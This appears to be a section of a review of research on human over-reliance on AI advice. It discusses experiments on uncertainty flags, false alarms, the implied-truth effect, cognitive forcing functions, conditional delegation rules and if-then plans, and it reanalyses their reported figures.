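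Mozannar and colleagues conclude that showing recommendations in this form is not an effective strategy. The physicians' flags may have done better for several reasons. The recommendations gave one instruction for a whole group of similar cases, while the physicians' ratings applied to the specific advice they were reading. Half of that advice was wrong, so physicians could gain a lot by rejecting the incorrect advice, whereas GPT-3.5 was usually right about the exam questions and its explanations already indicated some of its uncertainty.

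The participants also differed in expertise. A physician who sees a red light can fall back on her medical training, but many of the online workers had no better answer to the exam questions than GPT-3.5's. All the workers had also seen a card showing the AI's accuracy, while the physicians in the control group saw only the advice.

The results may also conflict less than they seem to. On the traffic-light task, people who had only recommendations were 4.2 points more accurate than people who had neither recommendations nor lessons. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but its interval, from about zero to 9 points, includes the physicians' 7.6. Only the exam result, where accuracy was lower with recommendations, is hard to reconcile with the trial. Behzad and colleagues' experiment, which showed people how accurate the AI had been on similar cases, also suggests that information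 about a region can help at the moment of decision.

### Highlighting the doubtful parts of an answer

A flag can mark a single word or number instead of a whole answer. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) tested this in the second of two experiments in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*. They had 120 US online workers use a search tool to decide which of two SUVs had more cargo space for its length. The tool ran on GPT-3, an OpenAI model that was already old when the paper came out.

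An LLM produces text in small pieces called tokens and gives each possible token a probability. For one group, the tool coloured a measurement red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less. For another, it also coloured the more probable measurements green. A third group saw plain text. Everyone chose between two cars three times. The tool's answers were mostly right for the first two pairs, but its first answer about the third pair often contained an error.

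| Display | Chose the right car on the third choice |
|---|---|
| Plain text | 26% |
| Red only | 53% |
| Red and green | 58% |

The highlighting worked mainly by getting people to check. On the third choice, 31 people with highlighting began by asking the tool to compare the two cars on both measurements at once, and 15 of them asked a useful follow-up question. On the second choice, where the first answer was right, only 5 of 24 did. Among the 19 people who asked the same kind of question but saw plain text, only 2 followed it up on either choice. Most experiments record only whether people accept an answer, so this is unusually direct evidence that a flag can lead people to check it.

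The conditions were very favourable, however. The researchers had supplied the model with the correct measurements for every question except the first one about the third pair. The model was therefore likely to have low confidence in its wrong figures, and a second question was likely to produce the right ones. Checking took little time and gave people a better answer. In ordinary use, a model can have high confidence in a wrong answer, and this system would then colour the error green. Even under these favourable conditions, about half of the people who had asked for a full comparison didn't follow it up.

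Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, got a weaker result from similar highlighting. Their 400 participants answered two difficult law school admission test questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They gave their own answers first, then saw advice from GPT-4o that was correct about half the time. On the law questions, people who saw highlighting were more likely to keep their own answer when the advice was wrong. But they also seemed to follow correct advice less often, and they weren't significantly better at telling correct advice from wrong advice.

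The two experiments probably had different results because people could look up a cargo measurement marked in red, but when a word in an argument was marked, they had nothing to look up and had to judge the same argument again. A model's uncertainty can also be about which word to use and not about the conclusion, in which case the highlighting doesn't indicate an error.

In the same experiment, the only intervention that helped people tell good advice from bad was a plain reminder to verify the answer, and it helped only on the law questions. This is surprising, because general warnings had the weakest and most mixed results in the studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed. The experiment included just two law questions, so the result may not hold for others.

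In *Enhancing Critical Thinking with AI* (Zhu et al., 2025), people who saw warnings tailored to the AI's answer were more accurate than people who saw a standard warning or none. They got 89% of questions right when the answer contained a low level of false information and 81% when it contained a high level.

### False alarms and alert fatigue

A wrong flag may lead the user to a wrong decision as well as waste time on checking. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes nine readers who examined 20 brain scans with and without AI markings. Where the AI had marked something that wasn't an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called 63% of the scans unremarkable without the markings but only 23% with them. Very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable both times. The markings showed possible disease rather than possible AI errors,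 but a false warning about an AI's answer could similarly lead a beginner to abandon a correct decision.

If false alarms are common, people may stop responding to flags at all. Bo and colleagues describe this as alarm fatigue, also called alert fatigue, in which users learn over time to ignore unfounded warnings. This can be a reasonable response, because when the AI rarely errs, flags are more often false alarms, as are a doctor's own suspicions.

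Suppose a rating system gives a red light to 90% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. In the physician trial, where half of the advice was flawed, nine in ten red lights from such a system would be correct. In a clinic where the AI errs on 2% of patients, only about one in six would be:

(0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.10) ≈ 0.16

As AI systems improve, their flags therefore have to become more selective just to stay as believable as before.

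These experiments were too short to detect alert fatigue. The physicians saw six cases, and the car buyers made three choices. A flag that helps on the sixth case may not help on the six-hundredth, especially if the doctor has dismissed dozens of false alarms by then. Bo and colleagues suspect that their disclaimer would work best with new users or in short interactions, and they suggest showing it only when error rates are particularly high.

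A developer can reduce false alarms by flagging only the most doubtful answers, but then more errors will go unflagged. Users may lose the time that flags were meant to save if they have to check the unflagged answers too. In *Automatic Correction of Human Translations* (2022), reviewers used a system that suggested corrections to translated sentences. Five of them commented that reliability was critical. One explained that incorrect suggestions took extra time to consider, and that the system's suggestions didn't spare them from looking for errors it had missed: "I have to read the entire sentence again anyway." Less careful reviewers might assume that a sentence without suggestions is fine.

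### Do unmarked cases seem safe?

Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, studied how labelling some false news headlines affects belief in the unlabelled ones. When fact-checkers label some false headlines, an unlabelled headline may have been checked and found true, or never checked. The researchers showed mathematically that an ideal reasoner who can't tell these cases apart should believe unlabelled headlines a little more than if there were no labels.

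In their first study, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. For some participants, six of the false headlines carried the label "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". On a scale from 0 to 1, the label lowered the average rating of a false headline from 0.220 to 0.187. For the false headlines that these participants saw without the label, the average rose to 0.229. Both effects were small, and the second was about a quarter as large as the first. Of the participants asked about unlabelled headlines, 21.5% thought fact-checkers had verified them.

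The second study used a more obvious label. It stamped the word "FALSE" in red across the picture on 12 of 16 false headlines. The 1,568 participants were asked whether they would consider sharing each headline. Without any stamps, they said they would consider sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. With stamps, they said so for 16.1% of the stamped false headlines but 36.2% of the unstamped false ones.

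The participants' inference was partly sound. Sixteen of the 20 unstamped headlines were true, compared with 16 of all 32, so an unstamped headline really did deserve more belief. The harm came from the four false headlines among them. The stamps still did more good than harm, since at these rates a participant would share about 3.4 of the 16 false headlines instead of 4.8. But if the two effects stayed the same size, stamping less than about a third of the false headlines would increase the number that people share. (People would probably infer less from a missing stamp if stamps were rare, so the real threshold may be lower.)

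A doctor who sees no flag can reason the same way. If flags mark 70% of the AI's wrong answers and 10% of its right ones in the running example, about 7% of unflagged answers are wrong, compared with 18% of all answers. She is right to worry less about the unflagged answers, but if she assumes they are all correct, she will accept about five of the AI's 18 errors without checking them, including some she would have caught without the flags.

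When Pennycook and colleagues also stamped "TRUE" on 12 of the true headlines, participants could tell that an unstamped headline was unchecked, and the effect on unstamped headlines disappeared and even slightly reversed. An AI's display could likewise distinguish answers that passed a check, answers that failed and answers nobody has checked. The physicians saw a traffic-light rating of the advice on every case, so they didn't have to guess whether unmarked advice had been checked, but a green light on a wrong answer could do more harm than no light.

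There is less evidence about AI output. The nearest direct test is *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), in which 599 US adults saw 18 questions with answers written in advance by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Depending on the group, the AI refused to answer none, two or four of the questions. Half of the answers it did give were false. People did not find the other answers more believable when the AI sometimes refused, although that would be expected if refusals worked like warning labels. They were also no better or worse at telling true answers from false ones.

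This is mildly reassuring, but a refusal, unlike a flag, doesn't suggest that anyone has checked the other answers. In this experiment, refusals also carried no information about the other answers, because half of those were false in every group. The participants were therefore right to ignore the refusals, but they might still draw conclusions from the absence of a flag that does track errors.

The same study suggests why a company might prefer flagging doubtful answers to withholding them. People were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers less accurate than true ones. Giving a brief reason for refusing, such as conflicting information, raised satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91 out of 5 when refusals were rare, but made no significant difference when they were more frequent.

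### Teaching people about the flags

Users can also learn before they start that flags miss errors. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023) tested this with software that draws red boxes around suspicious areas on mammograms. In earlier work by Kunar's team, people missed more cancers when the box was absent or in the wrong place than when they had no software. The bright boxes may draw attention away from the rest of the image. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) therefore studied a system that puts a message beside the mammogram instead.

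Kunar and Watson trained people with no medical background to find masses in the images. In the first experiment, half of the 40 participants read that the boxes were likely to make them miss a cancer if the software was wrong. The other half read that the boxes greatly help people find cancers. Which message they read made no difference. In the second experiment, a stronger warning came with an explicit instruction to ignore the boxes. People who read it made fewer false alarms and missed fewer masses when the boxes were wrong, and they still benefited when the boxes were right.

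Half of the images in those two experiments contained a mass. In the third experiment, only 10% did, which is closer to real screening, where cancers are rare. The strong warning still reduced false alarms, but people missed as many masses as before. Errors are also rare in a good AI's answers, so warning users that flags can miss errors may help least with the errors the flags miss.

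## Prompts and forcing functions that turn knowledge into action

A doctor can see a warning or a flag and carry on as before. A forcing function makes that harder by requiring her to do something before she can accept the AI's answer. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, and examples include checklists, pauses before a diagnosis and a requirement to rule out an alternative. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, cite evidence that such steps improve doctors' diagnoses more than teaching them about errors of judgment does.

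Forcing functions and related techniques differ in what they ask of the user, and so in which premises of the argument they support.

| What the user does | What it mainly helps with | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers before seeing the AI's answer | Effort (4), because she has already done the work | Recognizing the case (2) |
| Waits for the AI's answer | Effort (4), if she uses the time to think | Remembering the warning (1), recognizing the case (2) |
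| Asks for the AI's answer if she wants it | Effort (4), because accepting is no longer the easiest option | Recognizing the case (2), still using the AI elsewhere (5) |
| States whether the case fits a known failure | Remembering (1), recognizing (2) | Making the effort to override (4) |
| Commits to a rule in advance | Remembering (1), recognizing (2), effort (4) | Getting the rule right |

None of these steps makes the doctor better at judging patients, so they help only if the third premise, that she has a better option than the AI's answer, is already true.

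Researchers often count a forcing function as a success if people accept fewer of the AI's wrong answers, but people can do that by accepting fewer answers of every kind. Suppose a doctor accepts 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, so her discrimination, the gap between the two rates, is 30 points. If a new step lowers the rates to 75% and 45%, she has become more cautious, but the gap is the same. She has become better at choosing if she still accepts 90% of right answers but only 45% of wrong ones, which widens the gap to 45 points.

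### Answering first, waiting and asking

Buçinca and colleagues analysed data from 199 US online workers who looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, the workers had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but on a quarter of the questions it misidentified the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing a different ingredient.

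Some people saw the suggestion at once, with an explanation that listed the ingredients the AI had recognized and compared possible substitutes. In one version, they also saw the AI's confidence when it was unsure. Others got the same suggestion and explanation with one of three forcing functions:

- They answered first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- They waited 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the image.
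- They saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button to ask for it.

There was also a condition without AI, and each person worked under two different conditions.

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion from the start chose the same wrong ingredient 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people with a forcing function (p = 0.003). They chose the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% for people with a forcing function. The three forcing functions did not differ significantly from each other. People with forcing functions still did much worse than people without the AI, who found the right ingredient on 49% of the same questions.

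Across all questions, people found the right ingredient about as often with forcing functions (57%) as without them (56%). The published averages imply that forcing functions also made people follow correct suggestions less often, 67% of the time instead of 72%. Three quarters of the suggestions were correct, so this small loss nearly cancelled the larger gain on the incorrect ones.

The table gives the implied rates for everyone, and for people above and below the median need for cognition.

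| | Right suggestions followed | Wrong suggestions followed | Discrimination (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, explanation only | 72% | 64% | 8 |
| Everyone, forcing function | 67% | 48% | 19 |
| High need for cognition, explanation only | 85% | 77% | 8 |
| High need for cognition, forcing function | 81% | 57% | 24 |
| Low need for cognition, explanation only | 57% | 50% | 7 |
| Low need for cognition, forcing function | 50% | 37% | 13 |

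People therefore seem to have discriminated better between right and wrong suggestions. But some of those who had to ask for a suggestion may never have looked at it, and people who ignore an AI can, through their own skill, still match its right answers more often than its wrong ones. If forcing functions had only made people ignore suggestions at random, people would have had to ignore about one in six to lower the share of right suggestions followed from 72% to 67%. This estimate takes into account that people without the AI found the right ingredient on about 40% of the questions the AI got right. People ignoring one suggestion in six would have followed at least 54% of the wrong ones. The actual figure was 48%, which suggests that people did choose better, though the difference is small enough to be chance.

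The task also made errors unusually easy to find. If the AI's list of ingredients left out the rice on the plate, anyone who compared the two could see the mistake. Forcing functions may have worked by getting people to look. They would probably help less with a fluent answer that gives no sign of its error. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people don't need forcing functions if an explanation makes checking much easier, as the highlighted maze routes in their study did.

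### The people who gained most liked it least

Participants rated the system as more complex when it had a forcing function (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64 without one). On average, they also trusted it slightly less and were slightly less keen to use it often, but those differences could be due to chance. Across the experiment, people who trusted and liked the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A company that chooses the design its users like best could therefore choose the one that protects them least from the AI's errors.

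Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing functions mainly helped people with a high need for cognition. This is consistent with the implied figures, in which discrimination rose by about 16 points in that half of the sample and 6 in the other. But they tested each half separately and didn't test whether the benefits differed. When the AI was wrong, people with a low need for cognition also found the right ingredient significantly more often (from 9% to 26%), nearly as large an improvement as in the other half (8% to 29%).

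The drop in liking was significant only among people with a high need for cognition. Their willingness to make frequent use of the system fell from 3.75 to 3.44, and their trust fell from 3.89 to 3.56. These people enjoy thinking, but they may have resented being told when to do it.

In this experiment, people with a high need for cognition followed more of the AI's wrong suggestions than people with a low need for cognition, who more often made mistakes of their own. Ibrahim and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence of the opposite, that people with a low need for cognition are more likely to over-rely on AI.

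### What people ask for

A design that gives advice only on request depends on when people ask. In the third of Marcoccia and colleagues' film experiments, people asked for the AI's advice much less often when money was at stake. That was wise, because the AI nearly always got those questions wrong. But the experiment had no questions on which the AI was reliable, so it can't show whether people ask selectively. If people ask less often about everything when the stakes rise, they will also miss good advice when they most need it.

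Mozannar and colleagues' 2021 experiment was a better test of selective asking because the AI was reliable on some subjects and trained participants had to decide whether to use it before seeing its answer. A fluent answer therefore couldn't sway their decision, but even participants who had written correct lessons often didn't apply them.

### Three changes to a language model's advice

In Bo and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4o, everyone answered before seeing the advice, which the researchers point out is already a kind of forcing function. The results therefore show what other steps add to answering first. Besides the reminder to verify and the highlighting of doubtful words, the researchers tested an *implicit answer*, in which the advice gave the reasoning for an answer but not the answer itself. On the law questions, people had to work out which option the reasoning supported. For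 the jars of beans, they had to do the last step of the calculation themselves.

The table covers the law questions on which people's first answers differed from the advice.

| Advice on law questions | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Discrimination (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 10 |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 27 |
| With doubtful words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 |
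| With the answer left unstated | 58% | 37% | 21 |

All three changes reduced over-reliance, but highlighting did so mostly by making people follow less advice of any kind. The study used the ratio of the two acceptance rates to measure how well people told good advice from bad. Leaving the answer unstated may have improved this ratio, but the evidence is weak (p = 0.09). Only the reminder improved it significantly (p = 0.04), but final accuracy with the reminder didn't differ significantly from accuracy with plain advice.

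With the jars, no change clearly improved discrimination. If any movement towards the advice counts as following it, leaving the answer unstated cut the share of helpful advice that people followed from 91% to 67%, and the share of unhelpful advice from 85% to 57%. Discrimination, the gap between those shares, was 6 points with plain advice and 10 with the answer unstated. If only movements of more than half the distance to the advice count, discrimination fell from 19 points to zero. The extra arithmetic seems mainly to have discouraged people from using the advice. Relative to the time they spent on their first answer, they also spent nearly twice as long on the advice as people who got plain advice.

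People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they had decided well. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5 before and after seeing the advice. On the law questions, confidence rose more after they had wrongly followed or wrongly rejected the advice than after they had decided correctly (p = 0.02). Within individual groups, this difference was significant only with highlighting. Highlighting also made people rate the advice as less accurate and less helpful.

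The reminder had a better effect. When people who got the reminder followed the advice, their confidence rose less if the advice was wrong than if it was right (p = 0.04). In the jar task, only people who had to finish the calculation gained more confidence from correct decisions than from incorrect ones. A user who feels less sure after a bad decision is more likely to recheck it, so a forcing function could matter even when it doesn't change the first decision.

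### Prompts for critical thinking

Newer work covers longer AI output, such as reports and plans, which people can't simply accept or reject. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* describes an experiment from July and August 2025 in which 214 people reviewed plans and drafts by GPT-4o for five writing tasks. The researchers planted an error in each of three plans and carried it through to the draft. Before giving feedback, one group picked a step of the plan and said what the AI might have assumed in choosing it. A second group picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed. A third did both, and a fourth just pressed "Proceed".

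In the raw figures, people who answered the question about assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts and rejected the fewest sound ones, as we would expect if the question made them better at telling the two apart. But their rate of accepting flawed drafts was significantly different only from that of the what-if group (p = 0.008), not from that of people who pressed "Proceed". Users considered the what-if question more helpful, although the people who answered it accepted the most flawed drafts.

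A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, seems to contradict the first. It found that the question about assumptions roughly halved the odds of accurate feedback compared with no question (odds ratio 0.45, p = 0.002). But it also ranks all four groups in the opposite order to the raw figures and reverses the finding that people gave less accurate feedback on flawed drafts. The simplest explanation is that the statistical model predicted *inaccurate* feedback and the researchers misread its direction. If so, the question about assumptions did help, and the apparent finding that open-minded people were less accurate is also backwards. Someone needs to check the data before relying on either result.

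The question may help, but people could choose which step to examine, so someone could think carefully about a sound step and never look at the flawed one.

Two other projects tested *provocations*, short challenges to an AI's suggestions. In *It makes you think*, Drosos and Toronto (2025) had 24 people draw up shortlists with AI help. Some saw a critique of each criterion the AI suggested, along with alternatives. They found that the critiques could prompt critical thinking, and that people's experience of them depended partly on how urgent the task was and whether the critique gave them something to act on. In *Promoting Critical Thinking With Domain-Specific Generative AI Provocations*, von Davier and Forlizzi (2026) draw on two prototypes, one for interpreting art and one for privacy problems in AI products, to argue that provocations should be specific to the subject and adapt to the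 user's expertise.

These findings rest on what people said and did while thinking, so they can't show whether people accepted fewer wrong answers or just fewer answers overall. Specific prompts could still plausibly help more than general ones. A doctor asked "What might be wrong here?" has to remember which kinds of patients the AI gets wrong and work out whether hers is one of them. She has much less to remember and match if the prompt is "Is this patient young, with low blood pressure?"

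Designers can also use *partial explanations*, which leave out some of the AI's reasoning for the user to fill in. According to the 2025 experiment's literature review, such designs have reduced over-reliance, sometimes without lowering accuracy. Bo and colleagues similarly left answers unstated, and their results with the jars show how this can fail: people will skip the advice if filling in the gap takes more effort than the advice seems worth.

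### Asking whether the case fits a known failure

Before every decision, the doctor could be asked whether the patient falls within the AI's failure region. This would remind her of the warning and make her compare the patient with it. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that asking people to predict an AI's output may be a strong forcing function, which could explain why people seem to understand AI systems better in such tests than in real decisions. If so, asking people to make these predictions in ordinary use might improve their real decisions too.

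The question won't help if the doctor starts clicking "no" without thinking. Buçinca and colleagues propose using forcing functions only in the small fraction of cases where they are likely to improve the decision, and a known failure region is a natural place to start. In the running example, software could hide the classifier's prediction until the doctor records her own, but only for the fifth of patients in the region. Like flags, this works only if the software can recognize the region.

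### Rules written in advance

A system can ask people to decide beforehand where the AI may act, instead of interrupting each decision. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) tested this with content moderation, the work of finding abusive comments online. Reddit's moderators already use software that reports every comment containing a chosen word. With *conditional delegation*, the software reports a comment only if it contains the word and an AI model also classifies it as toxic. For example, reporting every comment containing "you" would be useless, but the model was good at detecting whether the word was part of an insult.

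The researchers recruited 240 online workers and kept 234 for analysis. Half wrote rules for Wikipedia comments, the kind the model had trained on. The other half wrote rules for Reddit comments, on which it performed much worse. Participants searched for words, read comments that contained them and added at least ten words to their list. Most could see how the model had classified each comment, but nobody saw the correct classifications. One group for each site wrote ordinary keyword rules without the model.

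The main measure was *precision*, the share of reported comments that were toxic. Conditional delegation had higher precision than the model alone on both sites (p < 0.001). It also beat ordinary keyword rules on Wikipedia, but not on Reddit, because the model there was so poor that some keywords were about as reliable without it.

This is good evidence that people can identify where an AI is reliable, because precision would have stayed about the same if their rules had selected the model's reports at random. Unlike most of the forcing functions, the rules therefore did more than make people use the AI less.

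But higher precision can mean missing more toxic comments, because the software ignored comments that contained none of the chosen words. The workers' bonus rose by 10 cents for every 100 toxic comments reported and fell by 10 cents for every 100 harmless ones, so acting on a group of comments increased the bonus if the model was right about more than half of them. A moderator who wrote only the safest rules would therefore raise precision but earn less.

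Some workers also saw a list of the words that most often led the model to call a comment toxic. The list helped them write rules faster but not better. On Reddit, their combined rules had lower precision than ordinary keyword rules (p = 0.004), perhaps because the list drew them to a common swear word that people there also used in harmless comments.

The doctor could likewise write a rule that makes the software hide the classifier's prediction for young patients with low blood pressure. She would write it once, when she had time to think, and wouldn't have to remember it or notice which patients it covers. With an exact rule, accuracy in the running example is 91%. If the rule also hid the prediction in a tenth of the other cases by mistake, accuracy would be 89.4%. The software would repeat that mistake until someone corrected the rule, and an update to the classifier could make even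 a good rule wrong. She would still have to judge the excluded patients herself or pass them to someone who could.

### If-then plans

When software can't apply a rule, a person might train herself to do it. According to The Behavioral Scientist's *Implementation intentions*, the psychologist Peter Gollwitzer distinguished in 1999 between a goal and an *implementation intention*, or if-then plan. "I will be careful with the classifier" is a goal. "If the patient is young and has low blood pressure, I will read the chart before I look at the prediction" is an if-then plan, because it names a situation to recognize and an action to take. "If the prediction looks doubtful, I will check it" has the same form, but she still has to decide when a prediction is doubtful.

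Sheeran, Webb and Gollwitzer report that, across the first 15 studies, such plans had a medium-sized effect on whether people achieved their goals (d = 0.70). If the scores were normally distributed, the average person with a plan would do better than about three quarters of people without one. *Psychological Frameworks for Persuasive Information and Communications Technologies* (2018) cites a later review of 94 tests as evidence that the plans work.

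Sheeran and colleagues say if-then plans work because the situation named in the plan comes to mind more easily, so people notice it quickly, and because the planned response becomes automatic. This would help a doctor on a busy ward where she most needs it, in recognizing the situation and in the effort of responding. Gollwitzer and Oettingen describe an experiment in which people repeated speech played in one ear while other speech played in the other. Words describing the relevant situation disrupted their attention more if they had made an if-then plan than if they had only set a goal. The doctor's plan might similarly make a low blood-pressure reading catch her eye while she is thinking about something else.

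The automatic response can also spread too far. In two of three experiments where people classified objects quickly, Bieleke et al. (2018) found evidence that plans also sped up the planned response in similar situations that the plan didn't mention. This helped when the response was right and did harm when it wasn't. A doctor who plans to set aside predictions about young patients with low blood pressure might also start setting aside good predictions about young patients whose blood pressure is normal.

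Gollwitzer and Sheeran have proposed if-then plans for consumer decisions, but nobody seems to have tested them with automation or AI advice. The effect sizes come from studies of goals that people already had but often failed to pursue. It is not known whether plans would help someone override a persuasive answer on the screen. Testing this would take little extra work, since a plan adds one sentence to a lesson.

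### The experiment that is mostly missing

Experiments rarely combine a forcing function with information about where the AI errs. In Blanchard and colleagues' table of 18 studies, each study has at most one type of cue, either in the AI's output or about the kind of content. The table classifies Buçinca and colleagues' forcing functions as the first type and Cabrera and colleagues' behaviour descriptions as the second.

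Mozannar and colleagues' 2021 experiment did combine lessons with a hidden answer, but its groups don't allow the two effects to be separated.

A full experiment would randomly assign people to four groups. One would get an accurate description of a failure region, one would get a forcing function, one would get both and one would get neither. Researchers would then record how often each group accepted the AI's answers inside and outside the region. These invented figures show two ways the experiment could turn out:

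| Group | Accepted outside the region | Accepted inside the region | Regional difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 90% | 80% | 10 |
| Forcing function only | 80% | 70% | 10 |
| Description only | 88% | 64% | 24 |
| Both, if forcing only adds caution | 78% | 54% | 24 |
| Both, if forcing helps people use the description | 86% | 30% | 56 |

In either outcome, people given both interventions accept fewer of the AI's answers inside the region than people given only the description. A researcher who looked only there would call the forcing function a success in both cases, so telling the outcomes apart requires comparing how often people accept answers outside the region too.

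Participants would have to be better than the AI in the region where it errs, or they would have no reason to override it. It would also help to compare two forcing functions that take equally long, one that asks whether the case fits the description of that region and one that only makes people wait. If both worked equally well, people would have needed only time to use what they knew. If the question worked better, their problem would have been recognizing the cases where that knowledge applied.
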